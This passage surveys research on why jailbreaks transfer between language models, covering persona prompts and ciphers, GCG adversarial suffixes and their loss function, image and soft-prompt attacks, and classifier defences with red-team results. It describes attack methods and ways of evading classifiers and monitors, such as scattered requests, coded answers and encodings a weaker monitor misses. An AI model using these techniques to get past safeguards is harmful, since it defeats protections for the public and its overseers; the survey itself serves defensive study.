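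A second test partly avoids this problem. The researchers used a program to write new adversarial suffixes against each student, before and after distillation. At every cut-off, the suffixes written after distillation worked better on the teachers than those written before. The transfer rate rose only marginally for the smallest models, but by almost half or more for the larger ones.

One student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, also became safer. A well-known persona prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen and was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt lost most of its strength as Qwen trained on Llama's harmless answers. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from this case, since the prompt was one of the most successful in the set and had the widest gap between models. Still, it shows that distillation can also pass on resistance to an exploit.

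It also complicates the argument about safety training. Angell compared the result to "subliminal learning", an experiment in which researchers told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also developed a preference for owls. Harmless answers might likewise carry traces of the teacher model's safety training, such as a habit of caution. The original result rules out direct copying of refusals but not this indirect route.

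### Why personas carry over and ciphers seldom do

According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, persona-style jailbreaks carried over between models far more often than ciphers. The paper's persona-style category includes prompts that another model has reworded to claim expert backing, an educational purpose or a hypothetical setting, so it covers most of the plain-language exploits in the set.

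According to the paper, plain-language exploits carry over because they use what models have in common, while ciphers depend on each model's quirks. Training a model on human text gives it some idea of how novelists, teachers and experts talk, and of what people tend to tell them. The assistant axis that Lu and colleagues found in a Gemma, a Qwen and a Llama model is a more specific candidate for what models share. A prompt that pulls one of these models away from the assistant character can act on a similar structure in the others.

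A cipher works only if the model can decode it, and models differ greatly in this ability. Angell gave the example of a harmful computing request with its vowels removed. The model did not refuse, but it misinterpreted the question and gave ordinary advice on connecting to another computer. StrongREJECT gives such an answer a low score, so the exploit counts as a failure even though the safety training did not stop it.

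Ciphers may therefore transfer poorly because small models can't read them. Suppose only 5 of 20 models can read a cipher, and 4 of those 5 answer harmful requests written in it. The exploit fails on 16 of the 20 models, even though it works on most of the models that can read the cipher. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that reason better can decode more complex ciphers, which makes them more susceptible to new ones. Ciphers could therefore transfer better among the leading models than they did among these 20, at least until developers train models to resist them.

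The strength of the exploits also explains some of the contrast. Persona-style prompts were both the most successful type and the most transferable, and a stronger exploit is more likely to work on another model whatever the mechanism. Angell suspects that different types of jailbreak work through different mechanisms, and said that nobody had worked out exactly what causes jailbreaks.

### Other things that chatbots share

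Similar representations are a result of training, so a fuller explanation has to say which part of training matters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 base models of one billion parameters that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models trained on the same collection differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and calculated how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

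The table compares pairs of models. The correlation, corrected for sampling noise, shows how closely the two models' results agree from prompt to prompt. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model as a share of their success rate on the first.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Success kept by the best exploits |
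|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run, text and safety training | 0.984 | 99% |
| Text and safety training | 0.811 | 93% |
| Safety training only | 0.779 | 92% |

Chang and colleagues emphasise the drop from 0.984 to 0.811. Two models can learn from the same text and the same safety examples and yet differ noticeably in which jailbreaks work on them. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training changed. The pattern of weaknesses was so distinctive that results on 50 random prompts identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from with 98% accuracy.

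The last row matters more for transfer. Models pretrained separately on different text still had broadly the same weaknesses, and the exploits that worked best on one were only about 8% less successful on the other. An attacker can therefore usually reuse a good exploit found on another model, and needs to test the target model only to find the single best exploit for it.

Changing the text made little difference once the pretraining run had changed, but text may still matter. Two of the collections may differ only in how their makers filtered the same source. The choice of text also accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke, though it had little influence on which prompts broke them. All the models were small, had a similar design and learned to refuse from the same examples, so some of the 0.779 probably comes from those similarities. Chang and colleagues repeated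 part of the experiment with other safety data and found nearly the same effect of the pretraining run. However, they compared only models trained on the same safety data, so they didn't measure how well exploits carry over between models that learned to refuse from different examples.

Weaknesses can also spread when one model is trained on another's answers, as the distillation experiment suggests. Small models are often distilled from larger ones, and many companies build products by retraining an open-weight model. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied retrained versions of a Llama 2 chat model. Using only the original model's representations of a jailbreak prompt, a probe could predict with about 75% accuracy whether the prompt would work on a retrained version that was new to the probe.

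Safety training can also leave the same gaps in unrelated models. If most developers collect harmful requests in plain modern prose, their models will all have too little training in refusing requests written as verse or as questions about the past. The poetry results fit this explanation. Verse worked on most companies' models but seldom on those from OpenAI and Anthropic. These two companies probably trained their models on a wider range of harmful requests or trained them more effectively, since their models are unlikely to represent poetry entirely differently. Similar representations may explain why many models share a weakness, but a developer can still remove it from its own model.

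Every chatbot also has to balance following instructions against refusing some of them, so attackers can exploit the same conflict in every chatbot. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found some support for a common mechanism inside individual models. They computed a direction from one class of jailbreak and used it to make quite different classes less effective. Kirch and colleagues found evidence against this, as their probes often failed on types of attack that were missing from the training data. Both findings could be right if jailbreaks share one mechanism but also have others of their own.

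*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* puts less weight on representations, arguing that text exploits transfer because every model accepts the same text as input. In its experiments, attacks that altered language models' internal numbers directly, without changing the text, jailbroke the models they were designed for but failed on others.

The two accounts can be reconciled. The nearest-neighbour measure checks only which prompts lie close together, so two models can score as similar even if they represent those prompts with entirely different numbers. An edit to one model's numbers is then meaningless in the other. But each model encodes a sentence in its own way, so the same sentence can end up in the corresponding place in both.

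### Tests on other models

The study by Angell and colleagues covers three families of models released by the end of 2024, none with more than 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models without input or output classifiers, so the results concern what the models themselves will answer. Applying the similarity measure to Claude or GPT would require access to their representations, which the companies do not give to outsiders. The distillation experiment has only three pairs, one set of training settings and one type of newly written attack.

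Researchers can compare models by their behaviour without access to their internals. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this for 79 models from 24 providers in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They used test results from some models to predict how susceptible others would be, and found that defences could carry over between models. Their results support the broader idea that similar models have similar weaknesses, across a much wider range of companies, but don't show whether representations are the reason.

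In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) studied how jailbreaks transfer from large models to very small ones, with between 125 million and one billion parameters. Transfer rates varied, but the small models gave a recognisably different share of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to harmless ones. They could therefore use the small models' answers to flag likely jailbreaks before the large model replied.

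The closest follow-up, *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. It compared the representations of 20 models using four measures of similarity, and tested how well adversarial suffixes transferred between the models. Within a family, suffixes transferred better between more similar models, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.91. Between families, the relationship reversed on all four measures, with correlations from −0.30 to −0.69. Models from different families may differ so much in their general resistance to attack that similarity matters little by comparison. The reversal is still hard to reconcile with a simple rule that similar representations lead to more transfer. But these results are for suffixes, and plain-language exploits might behave differently.

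Wertheizer and colleagues also ran the opposite of the distillation experiment. They trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, while leaving their handling of harmless prompts largely unchanged. The success rate of suffixes found on other models fell from 36% to 1.1% on Mistral 7B, and to 1.1% or lower on the other four models. The training also pushed harmful prompts towards the refusal direction, which would lower attack success by itself. But they report that pushing the representations apart was enough on its own to bring attack success close to zero, although it then damaged ordinary answers.

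The defence did much less against an attack that rephrases the request in plain language. Aimed directly at the defended Llama 3 8B, this attack succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 50% before the training. The researchers suggest that changes in meaning don't have to pass through the part of the representation that their method alters. If so, models can share a weakness to plain-language exploits even after training has removed much of the similarity that lets suffixes transfer.

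## Why machine-optimised exploits often stay with one model

In a 2023 experiment, a program wrote adversarial suffixes, which are strings of near-gibberish, to break small open-weight models, and some of them also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Much of the belief that one exploit can break every chatbot comes from this result. Later researchers found that such suffixes seldom work on models with more thorough safety training. Machine-optimised images carry over even less.

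### How a program writes a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for tokens to put after it. The aim is to make the model open its answer with a phrase that agrees to the request. The program measures its progress by:

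loss = −ln P(agreeing phrase | request + suffix)

If a suffix raises the probability of the agreeing phrase from 0.01% to 50%, the loss falls from 9.2 to 0.7. At each step, the program uses the model's parameters to estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss, tests some of them and keeps the best. The loss does not measure readability, so the result usually looks like nonsense.

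The formula covers only the opening phrase of the answer, so GCG depends on the model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun, a weakness that Qi and colleagues measured.

The search needs access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep private. Zou and colleagues ran it on open-weight models instead, mainly two sizes of Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent these to commercial models.

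| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four strings works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These results were surprising, because the program had never had access to any of the five models. But the highest figures, in the last row, come from giving each request four chances to succeed, and every prompt was also tried eight times on PaLM 2. The attacks almost always failed on Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was not an arbitrary substitute for GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why their suffixes worked best on OpenAI's models.

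A suffix could also become too specialised. In the first half of one search, success on the commercial models rose as the loss fell, but in the second half the loss levelled off and success began to decline.

### Suffixes that failed on better-trained models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on 13 open-weight models. Seven, including Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, were trained to behave as assistants by imitating example answers. The other six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, were also trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

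The researchers took the three groups of source models that worked best in 2023 and made three suffixes for each group. They measured how much the suffixes raised the success rate above that of the plain requests. On all six preference-trained models, the average increase was close to zero. The suffixes worked on some of the other models, such as MPT and Koala, but hardly at all on OpenChat.

Better source models did not solve the problem. Suffixes written on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although both models belong to the same family. Many suffixes did not even work on the model they were written for. On Llama 2 13B, they raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average, although each took up to 24 hours to compute.

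Those searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the original work, and the extra length could have made transfer worse, given the decline that Zou and colleagues had seen. Meade and colleagues therefore ran a version with 500 steps and the original scoring method. Their results resembled the earlier ones on the four models that both studies covered, but the suffixes still failed on Llama 2 7B. They also reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They conclude that the 2023 results were correct for the models in that study but that the general claim was too broad.

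The type of safety training seemed to matter more than how often a model refused plain requests. Meade and colleagues trained one model to copy the answers of Llama 2 7B, including its refusals. It was almost as safe as the original on ordinary safety tests, but it lacked the original's resistance to suffixes. After 100 steps of searching, suffixes had raised success by at least 40 percentage points on the models trained by imitation but had not raised it at all on Llama 2 7B. By contrast, when Angell and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Llama's answers, the Qwen model gained some resistance to a persona prompt.

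It is less certain that preference optimisation itself causes the difference. In the one direct comparison, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one by imitation and one by preference optimisation, and found them equally easy to break. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference optimisation to work well. Companies had also put several of the resistant models through extensive red-teaming, so the amount and quality of safety training may matter as much as the method.

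*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. Researchers wrote suffixes for prompt injections against Qwen3-4B and kept those that worked. These succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen3 models but mostly failed on models from other companies, where the best result was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Suffixes can fail even on a modified copy of the same model. *Snare* (2026), which presents a defence against suffixes, reports that the success rate of suffixes that worked well on a base model dropped to zero on versions adapted with lightweight retraining.

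### Which suffixes carry over

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that predict where a suffix will work. For each of four small models, they used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on other requests and, in some cases, on another model.

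Three properties predicted success, all measured against the target model's refusal direction:

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the request, without any suffix, already lies along the refusal direction. Requests with a high value are harder to jailbreak.
- **Suffix push** is how far the suffix moves the request back along that direction, away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is how far the suffix moves the request in all other directions combined.

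Let v be the refusal direction, a the representation of the plain request and a′ its representation with the suffix. Refusal connectivity is a · v, and suffix push is a · v − a′ · v. For a two-number example, suppose v is (1, 0), a is (6, 2) and a′ is (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 6, the suffix push is 6 − 1 = 5 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

Suffix push was the suffixes' most important property. Orthogonal shift also helped, but how much depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix written for one question about explosives would not necessarily work best on another. Some suffixes failed on the request the program had written them for but worked on others.

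Most of these data concern different requests to the same model, so they are better evidence of why a suffix is universal than of why it transfers. The comparison between models covers only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes developed on Llama, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Attacks in the agent contests followed the same pattern. The three properties also predicted which of Llama's suffixes would work on Qwen, but Qwen's suffixes succeeded too rarely on Llama for the same analysis.

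The predictors still help to explain why transfer fails. GCG doesn't directly measure how far a suffix pushes a model away from refusal. It searches for any string that makes one model's agreeing phrase more likely, and a string that pushes Llama away from refusal may move Qwen in an unrelated direction or not at all. When Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push, success across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal role for the push, but the suffixes remained unreliable.

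### Searches that demanded too much

Some of the failures came from the search method. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that GCG's target is much narrower than a harmful answer. An ordinary GCG search looks only for prompts that make one model start its answer with exact words chosen in advance. Some prompts jailbreak both that model and another, but most of the prompts GCG looks for may work only on the first.

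The researchers identified two needless constraints in GCG. It requires an opening that the model might not use even when it complies, and it penalises small differences in wording or layout through to the end of the target phrase. Models differ in these habits; Llama 3, for example, tends to put the headings of numbered steps in bold, while Llama 2 does not. A search that requires one layout can therefore devote effort to matching one model's formatting.

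Relaxing both constraints raised the average success rate across seven target models from 18.4% to 50.3%. The prompts were optimised on Llama 3 8B and tested on 200 harmful questions.

| Model | Standard search | Relaxed search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
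| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |

The earlier failures therefore did not prove that prompts of this kind cannot transfer. Meade and colleagues had claimed only that GCG did not reliably find prompts that transfer. But their finding about safety training largely holds. The relaxed search made the biggest difference on weakly defended models, and the three most resistant targets still refused or deflected at least about four-fifths of the requests.

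Much of the gain may also come from stronger prompts rather than more transferable ones. Success on the source model rose from 31.5% to 85.2%. Average success on the targets was 58% of the source figure before the change and 59% after it, so it rose almost in proportion to success on the source. But with Llama 2 7B as the source, that ratio rose from 40% to 64%, which suggests that the prompts had become less specific to one model.

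### Images that work on one model

Many chatbots also accept images, which give an optimisation program far more to adjust than a short string of text. In the open-weight versions that researchers usually study, a vision model turns the image into numbers, a small network called a connector converts them into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 of these models. Their program adjusted the pixels of an image until the model gave harmful answers to many different requests. This worked on every model they attacked, usually quickly, but the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision model or the same language model.

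Optimising one image against eight systems at once didn't make it carry over to other systems either. The image jailbroke all eight and none of the others. This was as quick as attacking a single system, which suggests that the program had plenty of room to exploit each system separately without finding anything they had in common. In support, Schaeffer and colleagues give a rough calculation that a suffix of 20 tokens has around 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 10 to the power of two million.

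In tests, images optimised against one system transferred only partially, and only to nearly identical systems. Four systems started from identical parts and differed only in whether their developers had added extra training data. An image optimised on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the system it was optimised on. In another test, an image's effect on a system faded as that system continued training. Images optimised against eight close relatives of a target worked well on it, but an attacker would rarely have access to eight close relatives of a commercial chatbot.

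Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised a single image on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and paired it with many kinds of harmful requests.

| Target | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five other open-weight models | 6% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% |
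| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

The open-weight and commercial models were tested on different sets of requests, so only the change within each row is informative. The image barely affected GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered fewer requests with the image than without it. The percentages suggest a test of about 50 requests, in which case GPT-5 answered one more request with the image than without it.

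Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on these two models to their size. In tests within the Qwen family, the image worked better when the source model was larger or the target smaller. Better safety training or external filters could also explain the weak results, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of size.

Even on the open-weight models, the image accounts for only part of the attack's success, because the attack also changed the text of the request. On four of these models, the altered text alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, compared with 58% with the image added. One of the four, a LLaVA model, answered more than 90% of the requests with or without the image.

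### Shared inputs and private geometry

According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attacks on a model's input can transfer when models respond to the same input in similar ways, but attacks on a model's internal numbers usually fail on other models.

The paper proves this for two simplified networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently. As an invented example, suppose each network refuses a request when its score is above zero. Network A represents a request as (3, 1) and uses the first number as the score. Network B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (1, 3), and uses the second. Both scores are 3, so both networks refuse.

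If an attacker edits A's representation by subtracting 5 from the first number, A's score falls to −2 and A answers. The same edit to B's representation gives (−4, 3), so B still scores 3 and refuses. But if the attacker instead finds new wording that A represents as (−2, 1), B will represent it as (1, −2), and both models will answer.

Real representations have thousands of numbers, so a chance match is very unlikely. If a random rotation separates the two networks, an edit designed for one is as likely to strengthen the other's refusal as to weaken it. The average size of the effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the length of the representation. For 4,096 numbers, that is just over 1%.

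To attack language models' internal numbers, the researchers used "soft prompts", lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of tokens. These mostly failed on independently developed models but carried over well among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in later training. The representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models. The soft prompts varied widely in strength from run to run, which the researchers acknowledge limits their conclusions.

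*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reconciles the image results with this account by arguing that text is the language model's real input and that an image reaches it only as numbers from the connector. Each connector produces its own kind of numbers, so an optimised image acts like an edit to the representation, even though anyone can send the same file to two chatbots.

Independent evidence supports this account. The researchers compared the numbers that different connectors produced for the same images and found no similar pairs. When they skipped the connector and optimised those numbers directly against the language model, the attacks did carry over. Schaeffer and colleagues had already found that an image failed on a near-identical system whose developers had trained the connector differently.

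*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also reports an experiment with text suffixes, each written against a pair of vision-language models from the same collection on which images had failed to transfer. On the other 14 models, a single suffix could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, and it tended to do better on models built on the same language model. So text can transfer where images do not. However, building a vision-language model often removes some of the language model's safety training, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, so these models may have been easy targets.

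Cui and colleagues partly succeeded in carrying an image exploit over between models, so transfer does not depend only on whether an exploit is text or an image. Their image contained shapes that looked like letters, and they argue that many vision models recognise such shapes because the models have learned to read text in pictures. If the researchers are right, the image carried over because different models interpreted it in the same way, much as they would a sentence.

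Every chatbot can receive machine-optimised suffixes because they are text, but most still fail on well-trained models. For a suffix to transfer, the models must also respond to it in a similar way. The proof guarantees transfer only between networks that give identical outputs to every input, and real chatbots do not. They may agree closely on ordinary sentences but much less on strings that no one would write.

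### The contrast with ordinary language

A search program can exploit any quirk of the model it is run on, because it measures how each change to the prompt affects the model's output probabilities. A person using a chat window can't see those probabilities and must rely on approaches such as roles, reasons and stories, which every chatbot has learned. This probably explains much of why the best handwritten poems worked on models from many companies, while a suffix optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on a larger model from the same family.

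Some of the contrast comes from how people find and select exploits. Users often develop theirs on commercial chatbots and share the ones that work, whereas researchers usually develop suffixes on small open-weight models and report the failures too. Attacks found on weak models transfer poorly whatever they look like. A fair comparison would develop both kinds of exploit on the same model and test every attempt, not only the successes that people posted.

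Readable prompts can also fail to carry over to other models. Meade and colleagues tested AutoDAN, a program that rewrites whole sentences and paragraphs to produce fluent prompts. Like the suffixes, these prompts had very little effect on the preference-trained models. A program that selects sentences for their effect on Vicuna can produce a prompt that works only on Vicuna, even if a person can read it.

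Poor transfer matters only when the target's parameters are private. Anyone can run the search directly on an open-weight model, and the relaxed method succeeded on 85% of requests to Llama 3 8B. To attack a hosted chatbot, the attacker has to run the search on a close substitute, which is hard to find for the leading models. Exploits in ordinary language need no substitute, because the attacker can write and test them on the chatbot itself.

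## What safeguards around the model change

An exploit for a hosted chatbot may have to get past classifiers and other safeguards as well as the model's own training. On the best-protected systems, these safeguards have increased the time an expert needs to find an exploit from ten minutes to most of a day. But they cover only some topics, and they also block some harmless requests.

### Why a second barrier helps

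Persona prompts and dictated openings change what the model is likely to write next, but they have little effect on a separate classifier that only checks whether a text contains, say, instructions for making a nerve agent. An input classifier checks the user's messages, and an output classifier checks the answer, usually while the model is still generating it, so the company can cut the answer off partway.

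How much protection a classifier adds to the model's safety training depends on whether both fail on the same prompts. Suppose an exploit gets past the safety training on 20% of requests and past the classifier on 5%. If the failures are independent, the exploit gets past both on 1% of requests. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the safety training, the figure is 5%.

Some exploits probably work on both a model and the classifier protecting it, because many classifiers are language models themselves. Classifiers also tend to be smaller than the model they protect, which keeps costs down but can let some attacks through. AISI warns that an attacker could converse with a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

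A model's reasoning is another place to catch a harmful request. Most models in the 23-model test resisted the jailbreak better when they reasoned before answering. But the reasoning comes from the same model that the prompt targets, so it is less independent than an outside check. A company can use a separate program to check the reasoning for warning signs, but this works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning.

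Monitoring accounts lets a company suspend users after repeated failed attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Suspending the account after 20 blocked requests lowers that chance to about 2%. An attacker can open new accounts, but that takes time and may leave traces.

### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

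Anthropic built its best-known classifiers to stop people from using universal jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains, the classifiers are based on a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for instance, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

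A language model without safety training then writes many requests and answers for each category. The researchers have these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. This directly targets mismatched generalisation, because the classifiers see the same harmful content in many forms. If a new danger appears, the researchers can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

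After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 of them actively took part. They knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When the researchers required a similar level of detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all reports.

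Many of the better results exploited the scoring more than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually due to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues also took a random sample of the participants' prompts and measured what each layer of protection contributed.

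| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Participants had softened so many of the questions that this probably explains the low first figure. Even so, safety training stopped few of the remaining attacks, while the classifiers stopped most of them. The participants had written these prompts for a system with classifiers, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate the classifiers' strength by using attacks designed without them in mind.

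Safeguards that block only some requests can still hinder a long project. If someone needs detailed answers to ten questions and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that the classifiers could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and an attacker may find a missing answer elsewhere.

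The prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which protected Claude against requests about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

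People had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so it was unclear whether a practical system with a lower refusal rate would hold up as well. A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a partial answer. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

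The demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. In a real attack, someone without expertise could find that out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on new attacks.

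### A cheaper version that reads both sides

The first classifiers judged the request and the answer separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that do so. One scatters pieces of a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble. The other gets the model to answer in coded language that looks innocent to anyone who hasn't read the request.

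These attacks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capabilities less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, they then used a small classifier to screen every exchange and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be overcautious.

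The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. At each token, the probe calculates:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the model's representation across all its layers, while w and b are weights learned in training. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. During training, the researchers average z over 16 tokens so that one alarming word can't trigger the probe by itself. They also give most weight to the tokens where z is highest. Otherwise, a harmful conversation that began with small talk would train the probe to score small talk as harmful.

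If the probe's score is high enough, the system calls in the larger classifier and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2. A strong probe score can therefore outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards safe, and vice versa.

The probe probably relies on the kind of harm signal that Chua and colleagues saw return during the answer after a jailbreak had initially hidden it. A probe isn't fully independent of the model, since a prompt that changes the model's representations can also change the probe's score. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and an outside classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two outside classifiers did. The probe and the outside classifier each caught some attacks that the other missed.

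Human red-teamers tested all four designs. The table counts "high-risk" jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Cost relative to the first | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
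| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. According to Anthropic, the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Whether the final system is more secure than the two-stage system is much less certain, because there were so few jailbreaks. Even if the two were equally easy to break, 198,000 attempts would turn up no more than one high-risk jailbreak about half the time.

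Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But automated attacks have beaten strong classifiers, including an earlier design in this series.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means the system blocks one request in 2,000. Most users would never notice, but Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemist could be wrongly refused much more often than the average user.

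### Hours on one topic, minutes on another

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some took much longer than others. It measured how long an expert needed to find one for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

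In Davies' talk, the contrast is nearly as large within a single model. Jailbreaking it took about 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The developer had built extra protection only for biological misuse. A constitution about dangerous chemistry or biology does not stop a request for abusive messages. Davies adds that some providers' latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around 5 hours.

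These figures show how "everything breaks" and "some things are hard to break" can both be true. An attack may exist against every safeguard, but some attacks take much more work to find. A company can truthfully report that its biology safeguards withstood long testing even while users post offensive answers from the same model.

Open-weight models remain easy to exploit on every topic, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its classifiers and remove its refusals. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

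AISI attributes the progress mainly to investment in safeguards. In the first agent contest, as in the second, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The large improvements came in systems whose developers had added classifiers, trained the models specifically for robustness and fixed reported jailbreaks. This is strong evidence that capability alone doesn't protect a model, but it shows less clearly which measures help most, because companies introduced several at once.

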